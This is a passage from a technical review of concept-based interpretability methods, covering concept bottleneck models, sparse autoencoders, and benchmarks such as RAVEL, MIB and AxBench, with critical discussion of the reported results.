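Srivastava and colleagues prove the general case. Take a linear classifier with weights *w* on *d*-dimensional activations, and replace the activations with the outputs of *k* random linear units. The best head on those units reproduces the classifier with an expected squared error of at most

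λ(1 − *k*/*d*)‖*w*‖² if *k* < *d*, and 0 if *k* ≥ *d*

where λ is the largest variance of the activations in any direction. The label-free ImageNet model has 4,505 units on top of a ResNet-50 layer with 2,048 neurons, so random units in the same number could reproduce any linear classifier on that layer. LaBo, another model built on CLIP, uses even more concepts for its size, about 10,000 for 200 classes according to Tan et al. (2024), in *Explain via Any Concept*.

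Fewer units may be enough in practice. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out that a network's activations often fill far fewer than *d* dimensions. If the activations lie in a linear subspace of *m* dimensions, *m* random units almost always preserve all the information in them. On CIFAR-100, models with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than models with the same number of random units.

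A model with perfect concept units could be just as accurate as one with meaningless units, so this doesn't prove that a real model's units are meaningless. Accuracy can't be used to distinguish the two, at least when there are many units and the head can use them all.

Recovering a classifier from random units usually requires combining many of them. Srivastava and colleagues therefore propose comparing models at a fixed *number of effective concepts*, for example when the head uses about five concepts for each decision. At that limit, their model was 4 to 51 percentage points more accurate than earlier ones. The limit also shortens explanations, but it doesn't guarantee that the five concepts are the right ones. If a unit has learned to recognise a species from class-dependent labels, the head can predict the species from that unit alone.

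### A nonlinear concept layer

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* that the concept layer *W*₁ and the head *W*₂ of a label-free model are both linear, so together they compute *W*₂*W*₁*f*(*x*), which is just another linear classifier on the frozen network's activations *f*(*x*). On 100 ImageNet classes, such models were over 85% accurate even when the concepts were random strings like "yeoxs" or words from Wikipedia's article on Roman law.

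To prevent the two matrices from merging into one, they put a hidden layer with a ReLU between the activations and the concept units. The concept layer learns to reproduce the scores of SAIL, a model like CLIP. With this change, replacing relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points.

That is a real improvement, but accuracy with random strings is still around 60%, where guessing would give 1%. This is probably because SAIL's score for a random string is still a dot product with the image's vector. Thousands of such scores describe the image in detail, so the head can use them regardless of what the strings mean, although the ReLU makes this harder.

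The hidden layer also lowered accuracy with relevant concepts from 88.0% to 82.3%. To recover some of this loss, Tapli and colleagues trained the head both to predict the right class and to imitate an ordinary linear classifier. Accuracy rose to about 85.5%, compared with 91.3% for the linear classifier. But that classifier doesn't use concepts, so imitating it could encourage leakage, and Tapli and colleagues say this needs further study.

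They also propose a way to reject a bad list of concepts before training. For each image, they take the 100 highest concept scores, convert them into probabilities *p*ⱼ that add up to 1, and compute the entropy −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ. Entropy is low if a few concepts stand out and reaches its maximum of 4.61 if all 100 score equally.

| Concepts | ImageNet, SAIL | ImageNet, CLIP | Birds, SAIL | Birds, CLIP |
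|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 3.66 | 4.48 | 4.31 | 4.46 |
| Roman law | 4.50 | 4.48 | 4.49 | 4.42 |
| Random strings | 4.57 | 4.56 | 4.55 | 4.54 |

The measure works well with SAIL on ImageNet. With CLIP, however, it can't distinguish GPT-3's concepts for ImageNet from Roman law concepts, and it scores Roman law concepts as a better fit for birds than bird attributes. Tapli and colleagues describe the separation as consistent across models, but these results don't support that.

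### Testing the units against known concepts

Schmalwasser and colleagues tested the concept units directly on Elements, a set of computer-generated objects that vary in shape, colour and texture, so the true concepts are known for every image. The frozen network had learned from images with several objects, and the bottleneck model had to identify which of 36 kinds a single object was.

After training, an *oracle* head replaced each model's own head. The oracle head applies the correct rule for deriving classes from concepts, so unlike a trained head, it can't adapt to units that don't represent the concepts they are named after.

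| How the concept units were trained | Concepts correct | Accuracy, trained head | Accuracy, oracle head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc, single objects as in the task | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Post-hoc, several objects, all with the concept | 70% | 100% | 99% |
| Post-hoc, several objects, at least one with the concept | 89% | 100% | 85% |
| Post-hoc, visually different images | 77% | 100% | 21% |
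| Label-free, true labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Label-free, scores from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Label-free, scores from DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Vision-language-guided | 85% | 100% | 4% |

Every trained head was almost perfectly accurate, even on units that had learned the wrong thing. The vision-language-guided model predicted 85% of the concepts correctly, but its accuracy with the oracle head was barely above chance. Concept accuracy can be high even for a unit that rarely detects anything, because most concepts are absent from any one image. This model may do better on photographs, because Grounding DINO was trained on natural images and struggled with plain shapes on a white background.

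Schmalwasser and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The first, which affects post-hoc models, is a difference between the images used to learn the concept and those in the task. To estimate this difference, they train a classifier to tell the two sets apart from the network's activations. If the classifier's error rate is ε, the estimate is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it is always right. The estimate's correlation with the loss of concept accuracy between datasets was above 0.9 on Elements and above 0.85 in a comparison of CUB with a general set of labelled images. The estimate needs no concept labels for the task, so people can compute it before they apply a concept learned from other images.

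The second cause is systematic error in automatic labels. If a labeller reports a boat whenever it sees water, the "boat" unit will learn to detect water. In a linear concept layer, the pull away from the correct solution is proportional to the average of

(automatic label − true label) × activation

for each concept and neuron. It is zero if the labels are right, or if their errors have no relation to the activations. Random errors do much less harm, as the row with 25% random errors shows. They make a unit less confident, but they don't teach it to look for something else.

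Schmalwasser and colleagues propose measuring how strongly a labeller's errors correlate with the neurons, and leave methods for removing the errors to future work. On Elements, the average correlation was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. They prefer Grounding DINO by this criterion, although the model trained on its labels did worst with the oracle head. The differences are small and the correlation ignores the size of the errors, so the correlation alone is a poor way to choose a labeller. Computing it also requires true concept labels, which automatic labelling was meant to make unnecessary.

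## Comparison with methods that discover concepts

Every method described so far starts from a list of concepts written by people or a language model. Discovery methods instead search, without any labels, for directions that describe a network's activations well, and people name those directions afterwards.

Principal component analysis finds the perpendicular directions along which activations vary most. Independent component analysis usually whitens the activations and then searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as independent as possible. In their standard forms, neither method can return more directions than the layer has dimensions, although a network may store more features than that. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limit and have become the most common discovery method for language models.

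### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy the activations of a frozen one. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe the usual design in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*. It processes an activation vector *x* in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a score for every feature, *W*₁(*x* − *b*₁) + *b*₂.
2. The *K* highest scores stay, and all other scores and any negative ones become zero. The result is the sparse code *z*.
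3. The decoder multiplies each value in the code by that feature's direction and adds up the results, which gives the copy *x̂* = *W*₂*z* + *b*₃.

Training minimises the squared error ‖*x̂* − *x*‖². An older version keeps every positive score and adds the penalty λ Σ|*z*ᵢ| to the loss to push most of the code to zero. The code is usually much longer than the activation vector. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) rewrote the 4,096 numbers in a layer of Llama-2-7B as 16,384 features, most of them zero for any one input.

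The features have no names at this point. To name one, researchers show a language model texts on which the feature is high and texts on which it is low, and ask what the first group has in common. They can check the answer by having a language model mark new texts for the proposed concept and comparing the marks with the feature's values. Names found this way include "Byzantine Empire" and "Meningitis symptoms". These names are based only on which inputs activate a feature, so they don't describe how the feature affects the network's output.

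### Why unlabelled data cannot fix the axes

Suppose that two independent hidden variables, *s*₁ for "dog" and *s*₂ for "indoors", generate all the data through some function, *x* = *g*(*s*). If both are Gaussian with mean 0 and variance σ², their joint density is

*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(−(*s*₁² + *s*₂²)/2σ²)

This depends only on the length of *s*, which a rotation *Q* does not change. The rotated variables *t* = *Qs* therefore have the same distribution as *s*, and *x* = *g*(*Q*ᵀ*t*) generates the same data. After a 45-degree rotation, each new variable is an equal mixture of "dog" and "indoors", but no amount of unlabelled data could show that *s* was the better description.

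Locatello, Bauer and colleagues proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019) that unlabelled data alone cannot determine the axes when the hidden variables are independent and continuous. One can transform each variable into a Gaussian, rotate them together, and reverse the transformations without changing their joint distribution. Choosing the axes therefore requires labels or an assumption about the hidden variables. Whitening also leaves the rotation undetermined, and concept whitening uses labelled examples to choose it.

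Sparsity is an assumption of this kind. If dogs and indoor scenes are both rare, most activations lie close to one of two lines, so the cloud of points looks like a cross instead of a disc, and rotating it changes it. An activation of (3, 0) adds 3 to the penalty Σ|*z*ᵢ|, but with axes turned by 45 degrees it becomes two values of size 2.12, which add 4.24. Training therefore favors the original axes. (Independent component analysis also relies on the hidden variables not being Gaussian.) But the axes with the lowest penalty may not be the ones people have named.

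### Feature splitting and absorption

*Feature splitting* divides one concept among several features. For example, "striped belly" may become one feature for stripes and another for bellies. In *feature absorption*, a general feature fails to respond to some examples of its concept because more specific features cover them. For example, a "bird" feature might respond to every bird except chickens.

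The sparsity penalty can cause absorption directly. Suppose that a layer represents any bird by adding (1, 0) and any chicken by adding a further (0, 1), so a robin is (1, 0) and a chicken is (1, 1). Two sets of features, with every direction of length one, can both copy these activations perfectly:

| Feature directions | Code for a robin | Code for a chicken | Penalty for the chicken |
|---|---|---|---|
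| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1, 0 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

The second set has a lower penalty, but its "bird" feature does not activate for chickens. Keeping only the *K* highest scores also favors the second set, because that set uses one place in the code instead of two.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) looked for concept hierarchies in six kinds of sparse autoencoder trained on image activations. It linked general features to specific ones based on how often they were active together. Some of the groups made sense, such as one that went from birds to chickens to roosters, hens and eggs. Others reflected the image model's training on captions, like a "pool" feature that covered both swimming pools and billiards. Most kinds of autoencoder produced hierarchies only two levels deep.

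Even when a general feature stayed on, it often weakened as the specific one strengthened, which Grandien and colleagues call "soft" absorption. Designs that nest smaller codes inside larger ones reduced ordinary absorption but not the soft kind. A design with a built-in hierarchy made parent and child features activate together, but the parents were generally no more abstract than their children.

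Adding features doesn't always help, either. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which concepts a feature can pick out exactly in autoencoders that keep every positive score. In these autoencoders, each feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. If a layer stores an animal's size along a line, one feature can pick out "large", but "medium-sized" takes two that are active together, one for "bigger than small" and one for "smaller than large". No combination of features that must all be active can pick out "unusually small or unusually large", because any combination that includes both extremes also includes every size in between.

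### Isolating a concept: RAVEL and MIB

Huang and colleagues built RAVEL to compare discovered features with supervised directions on facts about cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, objects and occupations. The researchers give Llama-2-7B a prompt such as "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the supposed continent feature with its value from a text about Tokyo, which should change the answer to "Asia". If the prompt is about the language people speak in Paris, the same swap should leave the answer as "French". A method's score is the average of its success rates at changing the chosen attribute and at leaving the others unchanged.

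| What the swap replaced | Score, new entities | Score, new prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal components | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Subspace found by a probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| Selected neurons | 52.2% | 49.8% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| DAS, also trained to leave other attributes alone | 60.1% | 65.6% |

A swap that did nothing would score about 50%, because it would never change the chosen attribute but would leave all the others intact. The sparse autoencoder scored slightly below that, and only the versions of DAS (the learned rotation) scored clearly above it. All five supervised methods, including the versions of DAS, failed to separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, which suggests that the model itself ties these attributes together.

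The comparison also puts the autoencoder at a disadvantage. Passing activations through the autoencoder changes them slightly even before the swap, whereas a rotation is exactly reversible. Huang and colleagues also chose the autoencoder's features with a classifier that predicts the attribute, while DAS trained on the swaps themselves. A poor score could therefore come from the features or from how they were chosen.

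Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, removed that second difference. They gave neurons, principal components and sparse autoencoder features the same selection method, which learns from swaps which coordinates to replace. The table gives the percentage of swaps with the predicted result, averaged over layers, for some of the variables they tested:

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | Principal components | Autoencoder features | Whole vector |
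|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right answer, science questions (Gemma-2) | 76 | 63 | 64 | 54 | 43 |
| Position of the right answer, questions about colours (Llama-3.1) | 77 | 66 | 53 | 58 | 46 |
| A city's continent (Gemma-2) | 75 | 66 | 63 | 64 | 48 |
| Whether an addition carries a one (Llama-3.1) | 54 | 47 | 37 | 38 | 35 |

Autoencoder features were still generally no better than neurons when both were selected the same way. This result is more damaging than RAVEL's, because sparse autoencoders are meant to provide better units than neurons. No method did well on carrying in addition. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may not use a carry variable, or may store it non-linearly.

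DAS's lead deserves some caution. DAS trains on the same kind of swap that the benchmarks score, although they score it on new examples. Geiger, one of its inventors, also co-wrote both benchmarks. Makelov and colleagues showed that DAS can also find directions that change the output through a normally inactive pathway. Mueller and colleagues treat its score as a target for unsupervised methods, which seems the right way to use it, and the fair comparison is between neurons and discovered features.

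### Detecting and steering: AxBench

*AxBench* (2025) tested how well methods detect and produce concepts, rather than how well they isolate them. According to Peng and colleagues' summary, methods had to distinguish generated texts that contained a concept from those that didn't, for each of 500 concepts, mostly using the activations of Gemma-2-2B. The sparse autoencoder did worse than four simpler methods, including logistic regression and just asking a language model whether the concept was present.

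For steering, the model received an ordinary request, such as where to go sightseeing, and a concept to work into its reply, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model judged whether the reply was fluent, answered the request and contained the concept. Prompting and fine-tuning both did better than the autoencoder method, which raised the value of the feature that best predicted the concept.

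Kantamneni and colleagues found a similar result in 2025 on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They trained classifiers on the activations of Gemma-2-9B and on an autoencoder's code for the same activations. The code gave no advantage, even when labels were scarce, noisy or unbalanced. Peng and colleagues explain that an imperfect copy has less information about the input than the original. A sparse code could still make a concept easier to learn from a few examples, but the tests with scarce labels are evidence against this. After these results, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it would give sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

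Later work has recovered much of the loss in steering. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) attributes most of that loss to poor choice of features. Researchers usually pick a feature by its name, which comes from the inputs that activate it, but those inputs barely predicted which features steer well. A feature's influence on the output was a better predictor. Sadeghi and Becker's probes showed a similar gap between detecting and steering.

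Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data both to select the features and to name them. On AxBench, their features performed nearly as well as LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that selecting the features with the highest statistical scores is still not the best choice. Features whose directions resemble a probe's direction steer about equally well, so it may help to include the features that a concept is split across.

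AxBench understated what sparse autoencoders could do, because the useful directions were often already in them. But the best replies to AxBench rely on labels to find those directions. Someone who already has labels can simply fit a direction to them, so a sparse autoencoder should be judged against that method.

### Agreement with human labels

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas et al., 2026) measures how closely discovered features match concepts that people had already labelled. Klotz and colleagues trained autoencoders with 128 to 4,096 features on CLIP and DINOv2 activations for two photograph datasets, CUB (birds) and MS COCO (everyday scenes). They counted a feature as on when its value was above zero, and measured its match with a concept by the F1 score, which is high only if the feature is on for most images with the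 concept and few without it. Larger autoencoders find more matches by chance, so they subtracted the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size.

Every autoencoder scored well below linear probes trained on the same activations. Groups of features matched concepts better than single features did, as one would expect if training splits a concept across several features. Klotz and colleagues built each group by repeatedly adding the feature that best covered the images the group had missed. When they allowed up to 20 features per bird attribute, half of the groups contained five or fewer.

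Some features responded to something other than the concept they were matched with. The best match for "sports ball" responded to tennis scenes, including one with no visible ball. Features for "orange upperparts" responded to orange birds in general. For "purple underparts", which are rare in the data, none of the four highest-scoring photographs showed the attribute.

To test whether the matched features follow the attribute itself, the researchers used an image generator to change one attribute at a time, such as adding spots to a bird's plain breast or removing an umbrella from a street. After filtering out failed edits, they had 2,933 pairs of bird images and 2,534 pairs of scenes. They then checked whether features for added attributes switched on and features for removed attributes switched off.

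Matching and response to edits usually agreed, but for one common design on the CLIP bird data, matches improved up to 2,048 features while the response to edits peaked at a much smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger autoencoder can evidently have more features that correlate with an attribute without detecting it. Klotz and colleagues recommend moderately sized autoencoders. They also report that features for attributes the edit hadn't changed stayed fairly stable, though on birds these features still switched on or off about 21% of the time. The image generator may have caused some of this switching, since edits can have side effects.

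A feature that matches the human labels poorly may still be meaningful. Zhang and colleagues point out that a feature that seems to mix unrelated concepts may follow a single pattern for which people have no word. The human labels also contain errors. In one of Klotz and colleagues' examples, a bird with a plainly striped breast was missing the label. Still, the test shows that someone who wants a unit for a particular attribute can't count on discovery to supply one.

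### Finding what nobody thought to label

Peng and colleagues accept the results of RAVEL, MIB and AxBench but argue that these benchmarks test the wrong task. In each benchmark, someone specifies a concept and a method has to find or change it. Sparse autoencoders are more useful for discovering concepts that people don't already know to look for.

Their best example is work by Movva and colleagues on why some news headlines attract more readers. The method trains a sparse autoencoder on vectors that represent the headlines, selects the features that predict readership, and has a language model name them. Each name becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines about a certain topic get more clicks. The method produced more hypotheses that passed statistical tests than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

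Discovery methods have also revealed steps inside language models that would have been hard to guess. Lindsey and colleagues studied a model writing a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". A feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the second line, which ended with that word. Experiments that changed the features confirmed that the model had planned its rhyme. A researcher could have used a probe to test for "rabbit" at that point, but would have needed a reason to look for that concept.

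An unreliable feature does less harm when researchers use it only to generate hypotheses. If a feature suggests that a topic attracts readers, they can label headlines by whether they cover that topic and test the idea without using the feature again. In a concept bottleneck, the same unreliable unit would affect every prediction. This argument is convincing for positive findings but weaker for negative ones. An autoencoder may have no feature for a rare concept, so a search that finds nothing doesn't show that the network lacks the concept.

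### What a missing concept does to the others

An incomplete list of concepts leaves out information and can also distort the concepts on it. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) consider detecting sarcasm in headlines with two concepts, positive and negative sentiment. The two tend to exclude each other, but both increase with a third concept, the intensity of the sentiment. If intensity matters for sarcasm and isn't on the list, the relations between the concepts conflict. Parisini and colleagues call this conflict *frustration*.

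They detect it by comparing the concept directions of a bottleneck model with the features of a sparse autoencoder. For known concepts 1 and 2 and a discovered feature *j*, there is frustration if

sign(*S*₁₂) ≠ sign(*S*₁ⱼ*S*₂ⱼ)

where *S* is the similarity between two directions. For sentiment, the left side is negative and the right side positive. The similarity is not the ordinary cosine. It gives weight to a direction only if moving along it changes the prediction of a separate classifier trained on the task, which keeps irrelevant features out of the comparison.

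A simple case of their theory shows the effect on accuracy. Let the answer depend on the sign of a known concept plus an unknown one plus noise. Suppose that the unknown concept equals *c* times the known one plus a part unrelated to it, and that this part and the noise have the same total variance as the known concept. The best accuracy from the known concept alone is then

1/2 + arctan(|1 + *c*|)/π

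This gives 75% if the two concepts are unrelated (*c* = 0), 81% if they reinforce each other (*c* = 0.5) and 65% if they oppose each other (*c* = −0.5). In 600 simulated datasets, frustration made bottleneck models less accurate, both on the task and in predicting the known concepts. An ordinary network did about as well with frustration as with concepts that reinforced one another, so frustration had not made the task itself harder.

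The evidence from real data is weaker. Parisini and colleagues trained bottleneck models with and without the third concept to detect sarcasm and to tell gulls from terns. Adding the concept reduced frustration between the other two on both tasks, but the reduction was barely significant (*p* = 0.049 each time, over ten splits of the data). The ordinary cosine showed no difference. In both cases, the researchers already had labels for the "missing" concept and had left it out on purpose. The experiments suggest that the measure can reveal a gap in a list of concepts, but nobody has yet used it to find an unknown concept.

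### Concept cones

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) treats supervised and unsupervised methods as two ways of making the same choice. Both a bottleneck model and a sparse autoencoder end up with a set of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on. Adding these in any non-negative amounts gives a region of activation space called a *cone*. The methods differ in what selects the cone, which is labels in one case and accurate, sparse copying in the other. A concept direction *v* from one method is recoverable from the other if it lies in the other's cone:

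*v* = α₁*d*₁ + α₂*d*₂ + …, with every α at least 0

For example, an autoencoder with the directions (1, 0) and (1, 1) can recover a concept along (2, 1) by adding them, but not one along (0, 1), which would require subtracting the first direction from the second. On this view, a bottleneck model's concepts can serve as reference points for discovery, since a good autoencoder's cone (the set of nonnegative combinations of its directions) should contain them.

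This accounts sensibly for split concepts, which can be recoverable even though no single feature matches them. But the condition becomes too easy to meet as features are added. In a plane, the three directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) already reach every point. An autoencoder with four times as many features as dimensions, like the one in RAVEL, would almost certainly do the same with random directions. Every concept, even a meaningless one, would then count as recoverable unless the condition also limited how many features may contribute. Parisini and colleagues add that comparisons of this kind ignore which directions matter for the task. Requiring a labelled concept to have its own feature, as the method AlignSAE does, is much stricter.

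## Combining named concepts with discovered features

Several methods combine named concepts with discovered features so that each covers gaps left by the other. The free axes of multi-granularity concept whitening are a small example, and the language model Steerling, covered in the next section, also learns discovered concepts alongside its named ones. These methods differ mainly in when they introduce the names. The earlier they do so, the more a person can decide what the units stand for.

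### Reserved features in AlignSAE

*AlignSAE* assigns names to some features of a sparse autoencoder partway through its training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested it on GPT-2, which they had fine-tuned on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each question they asked the model was about one of six relations, such as a person's birth date or university. The autoencoder had one reserved feature for each relation and 10,000 free features.

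For 100 passes through the data, the autoencoder only learned to copy GPT-2's activations. For another 500, it minimised

*L* = *L*(copy) + 0.001 *L*(sparsity) + *L*(relation) + 0.01 *L*(separation) + 0.5 *L*(answer)

The last three terms are new:

- **Relation:** the reserved feature for the right relation should have the highest value of the six.
- **Separation:** the reserved features should not vary together with the free ones, which discourages copies of the relation elsewhere.
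- **Answer:** a small network should be able to predict the first token of the answer from the value of the right reserved feature.

The answer term works against exclusivity because it rewards the "university" feature when its strength also reveals which university. In a bottleneck model, this would count as leakage.

In a middle layer of GPT-2, the correct feature had the highest activation for every test question with familiar wording and for 91% of those with new wording, such as "alma mater" instead of "go to college". But every question involved exactly one of the six relations, so the test didn't measure how the features behave when a question involves none of these relations.

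To measure how concentrated a relation is, Yang and colleagues average each feature over that relation's questions and divide by the total, which gives shares *B*ₖ. The *effective number of features* is

exp(−Σ *B*ₖ log *B*ₖ)

The effective number of features equals 1 if a single feature has the whole total and 4 if four features share it equally. Top-1 concentration is the largest share held by any one feature. AlignSAE used about one feature per relation, whereas an autoencoder trained without labels used hundreds to thousands, with a top-1 concentration close to zero.

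This contrast is less dramatic than it sounds because the definition counts only the reserved features, so AlignSAE could not have scored above 6, whatever its free features carry. A score in the thousands must include many other features, some of which probably respond to the person's name or the wording of the question. Another measure, the mutual information gap, compares how much the two most informative features reveal about a relation, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.17 for AlignSAE and 0.00 without labels, so AlignSAE was better but still far from the maximum.

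### Detection without control

Yang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 uses these directions by adding the direction of a different relation's feature to its activations. In one case, GPT-2 then answered a question about a person's birth date with the name of their university. At the best strength, 85% of these swaps gave exactly the right answer for the new relation, although the figure in the paper's abstract is 94.8%. At five times that strength, only 23% succeeded. Most of the failures were still the right type of answer, such as "Geography" for someone who had studied physical therapy.

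Removing one term at a time gave these results, each at the strength that worked best:

| Training | Right feature highest, new wording | Successful swaps |
|---|---|---|
| All terms | 91% | 85% |
| No relation term | 17% | 5% |
| No separation term | 69% | 5% |
| No answer term | 17% | 72% |

Without the separation term, the features still detected most relations but hardly affected the answers. The free features probably carried the relation too, so GPT-2 may not have used the reserved direction. The last row is odd because detection fell to chance even with the relation term in place, yet most swaps worked at 50 times the usual strength.

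A harder task used 20 relations and questions such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?" The correct feature always had the highest activation at both steps, but swapping features gave very little control over the answer. Only 7.9% of swaps succeeded, compared with at most 2.7% for the unsupervised autoencoder. Yang and colleagues explain that a swap changes one layer at one position, while the model uses all the earlier positions to find the second person.

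Another test used 91 relations from FB15K, a database of facts. The correct feature ranked highest for 99% of training questions and 76% of new ones, compared with about 1% by chance. However, 91 relations is still a small set, and all the tests used one small model and mostly simple, template-based questions.

The discovered features contribute little to the named ones. Without the first stage of training, the right feature was still the highest for 97% of held-out questions, compared with 95% with it. But skipping that stage raised the reconstruction error by 61% and made the discovered features much more redundant. The discovered features therefore improve on a fixed list by preserving the rest of the activation.

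### Supervised codes without free features

El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) leave out the free features in *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*. They work with Stable Diffusion 3.5, an image generator that turns each prompt into about 1.3 million numbers. Each concept, such as "blond hair" or "on horseback", gets a block of ten numbers in the code. The block holds the same learned values for every prompt that includes the concept and zeros for every other prompt. A linear decoder reconstructs the prompt's representation from the code. The labels already make the code sparse, so training needs no sparsity penalty.

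Because a block's values never vary, concept *k* always adds the same vector *v*ₖ, and the reconstruction is

*x̂* = Σ *v*ₖ (over the concepts in the prompt)

The best fit is thus an ordinary linear regression on yes-or-no labels, so using ten numbers per concept can't express more than using one. Regression has the advantage of holding the other labelled concepts constant, but anything missing from the list either disappears from the copy or becomes part of the vector for a concept it often accompanies.

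El Harzli and colleagues trained the model on about 1,500 prompts that left out some combinations, such as blond hair with blue eyes in certain scenes. When they then changed brown hair to blond in the code, the hair colour was right in all of the more than 50 generated images they inspected. They caution that hair colour may be an easy case and that edits sometimes change other parts of the image. The version they tested has no encoder, so it can edit a representation but can't detect concepts in a new one.

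### Anchoring a concept during training

AlignSAE and supervised codes both work with the existing representation of a trained network. *Sparse Concept Anchoring* instead picks a direction in advance and pulls the concept towards it as the network trains. Concept whitening also intervenes during training, but its concept images are used to update only the rotation, whereas anchoring trains the earlier layers too.

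Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, tested the idea on a tiny autoencoder. It compresses a colour, given as amounts of red, green and blue, into four or five numbers and then reconstructs it. Besides the reconstruction error, training involves three things:

1. **Normalisation.** The network divides every activation vector *z* by its length, so all the vectors *ẑ* lie on a sphere.
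2. **Separation.** For each pair of examples in a batch, the loss includes (*ẑ*ᵢ · *ẑ*ⱼ)¹⁰⁰. This is 0.37 for a cosine similarity of 0.99 but only 0.00003 for 0.9, so it pushes apart only vectors that nearly coincide.
3. **Anchoring.** For examples labelled "red", the loss includes 1 − *ẑ* · *v*, where *v* is the first axis.

Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09%) had the label "red". The labels were deliberately noisy, so the same colour could have the label in one batch and not in another. Even so, red ended up on the chosen axis, with related colours around it. For concepts that need more than one dimension, the method can reserve a subspace and penalise the squares of all the other coordinates. In some runs, Fraser and Wielopolski used a plane for vivid colours, and the hues formed a colour wheel.

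They removed red in two ways. *Suppression* subtracts the red component from the activation, *ẑ* − (*ẑ* · *v*)*v*, and is reversible. *Weight ablation* permanently sets to zero the weights that write to the red axis or read from it. The table gives the increase in mean squared error for pure red and for its opposite, cyan:

| Training and intervention | Red | Cyan |
|---|---|---|
| Anchor only, suppression | 0.28 | 0.00 |
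| Anchor only, weight ablation | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Anchor and repulsion, suppression | 0.21 | 0.00 |
| Anchor and repulsion, weight ablation | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The errors for red are about as large as they would be if the network had lost all information about red. Replacing red with mid-grey gives an error of 0.25, and replacing it with a random colour gives 0.33 on average. Lime, purple, black, grey and white were unaffected throughout.

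The anchor alone made the axis detect red but did not stop the network from using the axis for other colours, so deleting it also destroyed cyan. Fraser and Wielopolski fixed this by adding terms that need no labels and push every example off the axis, strongly at first and weakly later, so that the anchor can then pull red back onto it.

The table shows the best models, chosen from 60 training runs for each design. Fraser and Wielopolski measured how selective an intervention was by calculating how well a colour's similarity to red predicted its error. Across runs, the *R*² was 0.95 ± 0.02 for suppression and 0.86 ± 0.15 for weight ablation, so weight ablation, which is permanent, was less reliable than it appears from the table.

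This is good evidence that a few labels can determine where a concept is represented, and that removing a concept cleanly requires an axis reserved for it. It is much weaker evidence about how many labels a large model would need. Colours vary smoothly along three dimensions, and an autoencoder has to keep different colours apart, so the labels mostly orient a structure that would form without them. In the 2026 published version, Fraser and Wielopolski claim the 0.1% figure only for their own setting.

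A later summary of the work, *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, notes that information in a transformer might also bypass the anchored axis through residual connections or attention to other tokens that contain the concept. It leaves open how many anchors a network can hold before they conflict or reduce performance. Fraser and Wielopolski note that even in the colour model, removed inputs may produce unusually short vectors before normalisation, which could reveal what is missing.

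### Discovering features before naming them

A bottleneck can also be built from discovered features that are named afterwards. *Discover-then-Name* (Rao, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024) trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's vectors for CC3M, a large set of web images. It named each feature by choosing, from 20,000 common English words, the one whose CLIP vector was closest to the feature's direction. It then froze the features and trained a sparse linear head on them for each task.

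The method doesn't require anyone to write a list of concepts, and it uses the same set of features for every task. When all three models used the same CLIP encoder, its accuracy on ImageNet was 72.9%, compared with 67.5% for a label-free bottleneck model and 73.3% for an ordinary linear classifier. On Places365, a dataset of scenes, the accuracies were 53.5%, 49.0% and 53.4%, respectively.

Meaningless units can also give high accuracy, so the names have to be tested separately. In a user study, people found the images that activated a feature more consistent than those that activated a CLIP neuron. Consistency was lower when a feature's direction matched its name less closely, and some features had no clear meaning. Rao and colleagues compared features with labelled scene attributes and found an overlap of 18.3%, slightly below the 22.0% from searching for the attributes directly with CLIP.

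The vocabulary also limits which names features can receive. Two features were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding those phrases to the vocabulary gave the features different names. Removing the word "bridges" gave them the names "prague" and "lisbon", after cities with a famous arch bridge and a famous suspension bridge, respectively.

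An editing test gives better evidence that the head uses the features as their names suggest. Rao and colleagues trained a model on photographs in which land birds always appeared on land and water birds on water. When they kept only the concepts related to birds, accuracy on water birds photographed on land rose from 57.5% to 71.3%. Removing those concepts instead lowered it to 28.8%.

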